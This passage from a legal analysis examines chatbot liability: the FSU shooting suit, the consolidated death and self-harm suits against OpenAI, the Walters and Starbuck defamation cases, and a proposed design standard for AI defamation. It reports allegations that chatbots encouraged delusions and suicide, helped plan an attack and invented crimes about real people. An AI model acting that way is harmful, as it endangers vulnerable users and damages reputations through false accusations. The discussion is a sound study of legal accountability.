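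The argument is stronger for ordinary users. Developers cannot review each answer before a user sees it, so if any harmful answer could lead to strict liability, they might block whole subjects such as medicine or home repair. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley allow that a court could treat general information differently from informed help with a specific crime, such as coaching someone who has explained a plan to rob a particular bank.

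### The Florida State University shooting

That distinction matters in the litigation over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months before the attack and that it helped him plan (Agraz 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder, and no court has yet found that he was the gunman or that ChatGPT helped him.

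Joshi would probably lose a claim that depended on *Rice* and *Taamneh*. Nothing reported about the case suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to attack the university, and Ikner allegedly used the same chatbot as everyone else. The allegation of tailored help ties OpenAI more closely to the crime than the companies in *Taamneh*, which merely carried ISIS's posts, but it does not show that OpenAI intended to help the crime. Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation in April 2026, which will face the same difficulty if the charge under consideration requires intent.

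Under the suit's design theory, Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built in guardrails that would alert someone when police might need to investigate "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. This theory doesn't require proof of intent, but Joshi must still prove duty and foreseeability. OpenAI disputed both in September, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

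Much depends on what it means for a company to know something that only its software has processed. OpenAI's argument is strong if a court requires an employee to have read the chats, but weaker if the court asks what a reasonably designed system would have detected, because the messages were on OpenAI's servers. Judge Seeborg moved toward the second approach in *Bouck* by letting a jury infer Meta's knowledge from its automated review of advertisements, though those fraudulent ads were plainly absurd. Individual questions about a campus can be innocent, and a system that reported everyone who asked them would send police to many harmless people.

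Joshi answered in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The word "conduct" matters because a claim about a missing alert system concerns something OpenAI failed to build, while a claim about the answers themselves concerns speech. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss as of early December 2026. Reese Gourley, who was injured in the shooting, has filed a similar suit.

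### The death suits against OpenAI

Most of the other cases are in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 the court there coordinated twelve suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge could manage them together. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Some users died, and others say they suffered psychological injury. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

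In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects to join the San Francisco group, including one over the suicide of Mathias Habib, who was 15. His family alleges that months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The three suits rely on product liability and negligence, but they also accuse OpenAI of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, accusations closer to *Carter*. Deliberate encouragement is the hardest to prove because the plaintiffs need evidence of what people at OpenAI intended, not only of what the model wrote.

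Another case filed that month looks more like *Winter*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They compare this to practising medicine without a licence. The comparison helps them argue that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care, since a doctor owes a patient a duty that an encyclopedia's publisher does not owe a reader. But they will have to persuade the court that a personal schedule is closer to treatment than to published information.

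In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg's delusions. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, and OpenAI failed to halt that case while the state cases proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. To prove causation, Soelberg's estate has to show that ChatGPT, and not an existing illness, led to his suicide, while Adams's has to show that OpenAI is responsible for a killing he chose to commit. The argument that users can reject bad ideas does not apply to Adams, because she never agreed to OpenAI's terms or had a chance to judge the chatbot's answers.

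Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated complaints on 14 October 2026, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had already brought a consumer protection case, which a federal judge returned to state court in September. Tone cites a tracker that listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August. None appears to have ended in a judgment holding a developer liable for a death, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

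## False statements about people, and the proposal to judge the design

A family suing over a death can rely on product liability, which does not require proof of what anyone at the company intended. Someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal has fewer options, because defamation law has its own rules about fault, some of them set by the First Amendment. The plaintiff must show a false factual claim, its publication to a third party, harm to reputation, and fault by the defendant. The wording varies by state, and Delaware's version, as Judge Meghan Adams sets it out in *Starbuck v. Google*, also requires that the third party would understand that the statement was damaging.

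Publication requires only one reader other than the victim. If Brian Lee looks himself up and reads about an invented robbery, nobody has defamed him yet. If his landlord looks him up, Henderson and colleagues would count the answer as published, and a landlord who forwards it in a private email has published it too. The company could object that it did nothing, since the user typed the prompt and the software replied automatically. Courts have accepted similar arguments in copyright cases, but Henderson and colleagues expect this one to fail because the company chose to build a system that answers prompts.

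Whether the company has stated a fact depends on what the user asked for, and the article compares several prompts. A user who asks what the model can tell them about Brian Lee is asking for facts, so an answer that calls him a robber is a false factual claim. The same is probably true if the user asks what crimes he has committed, although that question assumes he has committed some. A user who asks for a story about a robbery by a person named Brian Lee knows that the result is fiction. If that user posts the story as news, the user may be liable, but the company shouldn't be.

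In the hard case, a user asks the model for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on the night of 25 March 2023. The model may be writing fiction on request, or it may be giving false evidence to someone who already thinks Lee did it. Henderson and colleagues call this case ambiguous. The word "factual" helps Lee, since a user who wanted fiction would be unlikely to ask for facts, but the developer can reply that the user requested a case against Lee and got one. Google makes a similar argument in *Starbuck*, where it blames manipulative prompts for one of the chatbot answers that Starbuck relies on.

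### Disclaimers and *Walters v. OpenAI*

A company can also argue that it warns users not to treat any answer as fact. In 2023 ChatGPT showed new users a notice that it might get things wrong. One of the article's authors, who had a paid account, saw only a line of small print under each chat. Henderson and colleagues thought such notices would not avoid liability "except in very specific circumstances". On this view, a warning helps only if it makes the reader understand that the output is untrue, and many users would dismiss these notices as boilerplate. Lawyers had already cited cases that ChatGPT made up, and OpenAI promised "instant answers" in its own app store listing. The notices would also become less convincing as models improved, because each remaining mistake would be more surprising.

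Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how ChatGPT produced a false accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages that Riehl pasted in from the complaint. He then gave it a link, and it answered that it could not read documents online. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which Walters was identified as the foundation's treasurer and accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit did not accuse Walters of anything. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the complaint, and within ninety minutes he knew the summary was false.

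The Georgia court at first let the case go ahead without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. Tedone (2026) reviews these grounds in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*.

One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its information stopped in September 2021, before the lawsuit was filed. In a court filing, OpenAI also pointed to a warning below the text box about inaccurate information, and to terms of use that made users responsible for checking anything they published. Riehl admitted that he had not believed the answer.

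This is close to the exception that Henderson and colleagues had allowed for, so it doesn't refute them. But it is unclear how closely a future reader must match "Riehl's position" for the same defense to work. If the reader must be a board member with access to the real complaint, few plaintiffs will have the same problem. But if accepting the terms of use is enough, libel suits over chatbots are more or less finished, as Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

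Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because however much care a developer took, it could never offer a language model. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth. Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output was probably false. Henderson and colleagues had predicted this requirement of specific knowledge.

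The last ground was damages. Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can collect punitive damages.

The ruling for OpenAI is weak authority because it came from a trial court, and the plaintiff claimed no loss and did not rebut OpenAI's expert. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) still praises the ruling for giving developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check the output. But warnings cost far less than accuracy, and Henderson and colleagues had worried that companies would invest in warnings instead. An effective disclaimer also shifts some of the risk to users, who may be liable for repeating a false answer after being warned that it could be wrong.

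### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger argument than Walters about what the company knew. According to his complaint, he told Google on X in December 2023 that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He sued that October over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced after those letters. They include accusations that he raped a minor, an invented conviction for violating a restraining order, and a story about him shooting a man in the leg. Four place him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

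Google has not claimed that any of this is true. Its spokesperson said publicly that the complaints mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

Google's motion to dismiss assumed that AI output can be defamatory and challenged other parts of the claim. Adams denied the motion in July 2026. In Delaware, a claim survives at this stage if the plaintiff could possibly prove it. To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had asked him about things they had read. He also relied on a chatbot answer that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google argued that Starbuck could hardly accuse the chatbot of constant fabrication and then trust its figures. Adams replied that the number might be right, and that she had to give Starbuck the benefit of the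 doubt.

To prove actual malice, Starbuck must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the output, not just Google as a whole, had the required state of mind. Part of his evidence is another chatbot answer, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot answer seems to be weak evidence, because a model generates text about its own design in the same way as it generates text about Starbuck, which the complaint itself alleges is unreliable.

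His letters matter more, because Adams thought they might have identified the same 22 statements and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. Neither side had given her the letters, so she did not know what was in them. If he mentioned the Capitol riot in them, Google knew about a specific falsehood that its tools then repeated four times, which is very close to the situation in which Henderson and colleagues thought a company might be liable. But Google could not have learned from a letter about the riot that a chatbot would invent a shooting.

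Google cited *Walters* on both publication and malice. Adams distinguished it mainly because Cason had ruled on evidence, including which warnings Riehl saw, while Google's disclaimers were not yet in the record. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm, but Adams held that the emotional distress he alleged was enough for damages even under Tennessee law.

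No other American case has taken the question much further. Starbuck dropped a similar suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Battle v. Microsoft*, the other chatbot case in the article's table, went to arbitration.

### How everyone can escape blame

The rules on fault can mean that nobody is liable for a serious libel. The model has no state of mind, and its developer usually hasn't seen the model's answer. The user who passes it on may honestly believe it, which is a good defence if the victim is a public figure. A plaintiff suing a newspaper over a lie can at least demand the reporter's notes and emails. Henderson and colleagues conclude that companies are unlikely to be liable for defamation, at least of public figures, and they "find this troubling".

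A private person like Brian Lee is better off, because negligence is enough. But he would still struggle if a court asked whether the company should have foreseen that its chatbot would defame him in particular.

Correcting the model can make the developer's legal position worse. Suppose engineers notice that the model invents harassment charges against professors, and they write training examples to stop it. The fix will be incomplete, and when the next professor sues, those examples will be a written record that the company knew about this kind of falsehood. The developer may also have already lost its Section 230 immunity by doing this work.

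Henderson and colleagues admit that the problem shrinks if courts accept general knowledge that models make things up as enough, since every company has that knowledge by now. American evidence law also helps a little, because the federal rules stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence. The rules don't cover fixes the company made before the plaintiff was injured.

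So far the danger looks smaller than Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley feared. In *Walters*, OpenAI's best evidence was its work on reducing errors, and Goldman reads the order as implying that such work rules out actual malice altogether. In *Starbuck*, the alleged knowledge came from the victim's complaints, which a company receives whether or not it tests its model.

### The design standard

Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation. A court would ask whether the developer built the system using standard practices for reducing false statements. A developer that did would have a safe harbour, so it would not be liable even if its model produced a libellous statement. In a footnote, they describe this as a modified form of negligence. They oppose strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry.

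Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley suggest that a search engine presented as reporting what is on the internet shouldn't rely on a purely generative model. They also suggest that developers should use human feedback, and that the law should reward them for it. On sensitive subjects, rules could limit what a model outputs, require a label such as a statement that it cannot give medical advice, or favour a safer design such as answering only in quotations. The law already restricts how drug companies promote medicines and how corporate insiders promote shares. Courts could develop such standards case by case, or an agency could write them. Another option is to certify systems before release, as the European Union's risk-based approach does.

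Judging only the design, and not the developer's state of mind, also removes something that helps plaintiffs. It would no longer matter that Google ignored Starbuck's letters, unless responding to complaints were one of the required practices. The article therefore adds notice and takedown, under which a developer that learns of a persistent error must deal with it. The idea comes from copyright law, where a website can delete a pirated film. It fits chatbots badly because they write each answer afresh, so there is often nothing to delete. The developer could retrain the model, which may not work, or block a name such as Brian Lee, which would also block true information about everyone with that name. Henderson and colleagues think takedown makes most sense for output that stays posted on a site. They also warn of abuse, since people have faked court judgments to get accurate information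 about themselves removed.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) arose when an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement with minor errors. The Supreme Court required proof of actual malice so that fear of libel suits would not silence criticism of public officials, and it later extended the rule to public figures. Because the rule is constitutional, state legislatures and courts cannot replace it with a design test.

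The conflict mostly disappears for private people. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states choose their own standard as long as they require some fault, and a test that resembles negligence should qualify. Presumed or punitive damages would still require actual malice where the subject is of public concern. The proposal would therefore change least for Brian Lee, who could already sue for negligence, and most for someone like Starbuck, in whose case it conflicts with *Sullivan*.

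Henderson and colleagues reply that the constitutional limits seem "less applicable to AIs", which have no state of mind. This is in tension with a companion article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), in which Henderson, Lemley and Volokh argue that the First Amendment should often protect a model's output, chiefly because users have a right to receive information and use it in their own speech. If the protection exists for listeners, the model's lack of a mind doesn't matter much. Listeners lose out when a company withholds true criticism of a senator for fear of liability, just as they do when a newspaper does.

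One defence of the proposal is that a clear safe harbour might chill less speech than *Sullivan* does. A developer that followed a published list would know it was protected, whereas a company facing a claim of actual malice may have to hand over years of internal emails before it wins. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but only the Supreme Court could change it.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers a way around the problem in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with speech rights is communicating. The model has no rights, the developer built it to produce almost any text and has no particular message to convey, and the user who asks isn't the author of the reply. Users keep some rights as listeners, but Salib thinks these are weaker and so leave more room for regulation.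 On this view, a state could probably adopt the design test even for public figures. The judge in *Garcia* was also unwilling to treat a chatbot's output as speech, though only at an early stage of the case. But Salib's view would also give governments more room to control what chatbots tell people about politics.

### Praise, silence and the choice of a standard

A badly chosen design standard could make companies so afraid of liability that they suppress true speech, which *Sullivan* was meant to prevent. Henderson and colleagues want models to be factual, and they warn that a model that only praises people could hide true information about a sexual predator. But their test concerns practices that reduce false speech, and refusing to discuss anyone's misconduct is one such practice. A workable standard would therefore have to count the true accusations a model leaves out as well as the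 false ones it makes.

Choosing a score for models to reach would be hard too. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for accuracy on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. But a standard based on accuracy alone would favour a model that guesses when it is unsure over one that refuses to answer, because some of the guesses would be right.

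Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A model that declined every question would score zero, as would one with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A developer whose safe harbour depended on reaching a fixed score could have lost that protection that month.

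If courts let the industry choose the standard, the biggest companies will set it. Goldman notes that OpenAI in effect sets the standard by which courts then judge it, while smaller developers without its resources may fall short. Under ordinary negligence law, courts can find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of their industry didn't carry them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts would lose that power under a safe harbour for "standard practices" unless someone outside the industry wrote the list. Whoever wrote it would have to decide how many correct answers users should lose to prevent one false accusation.
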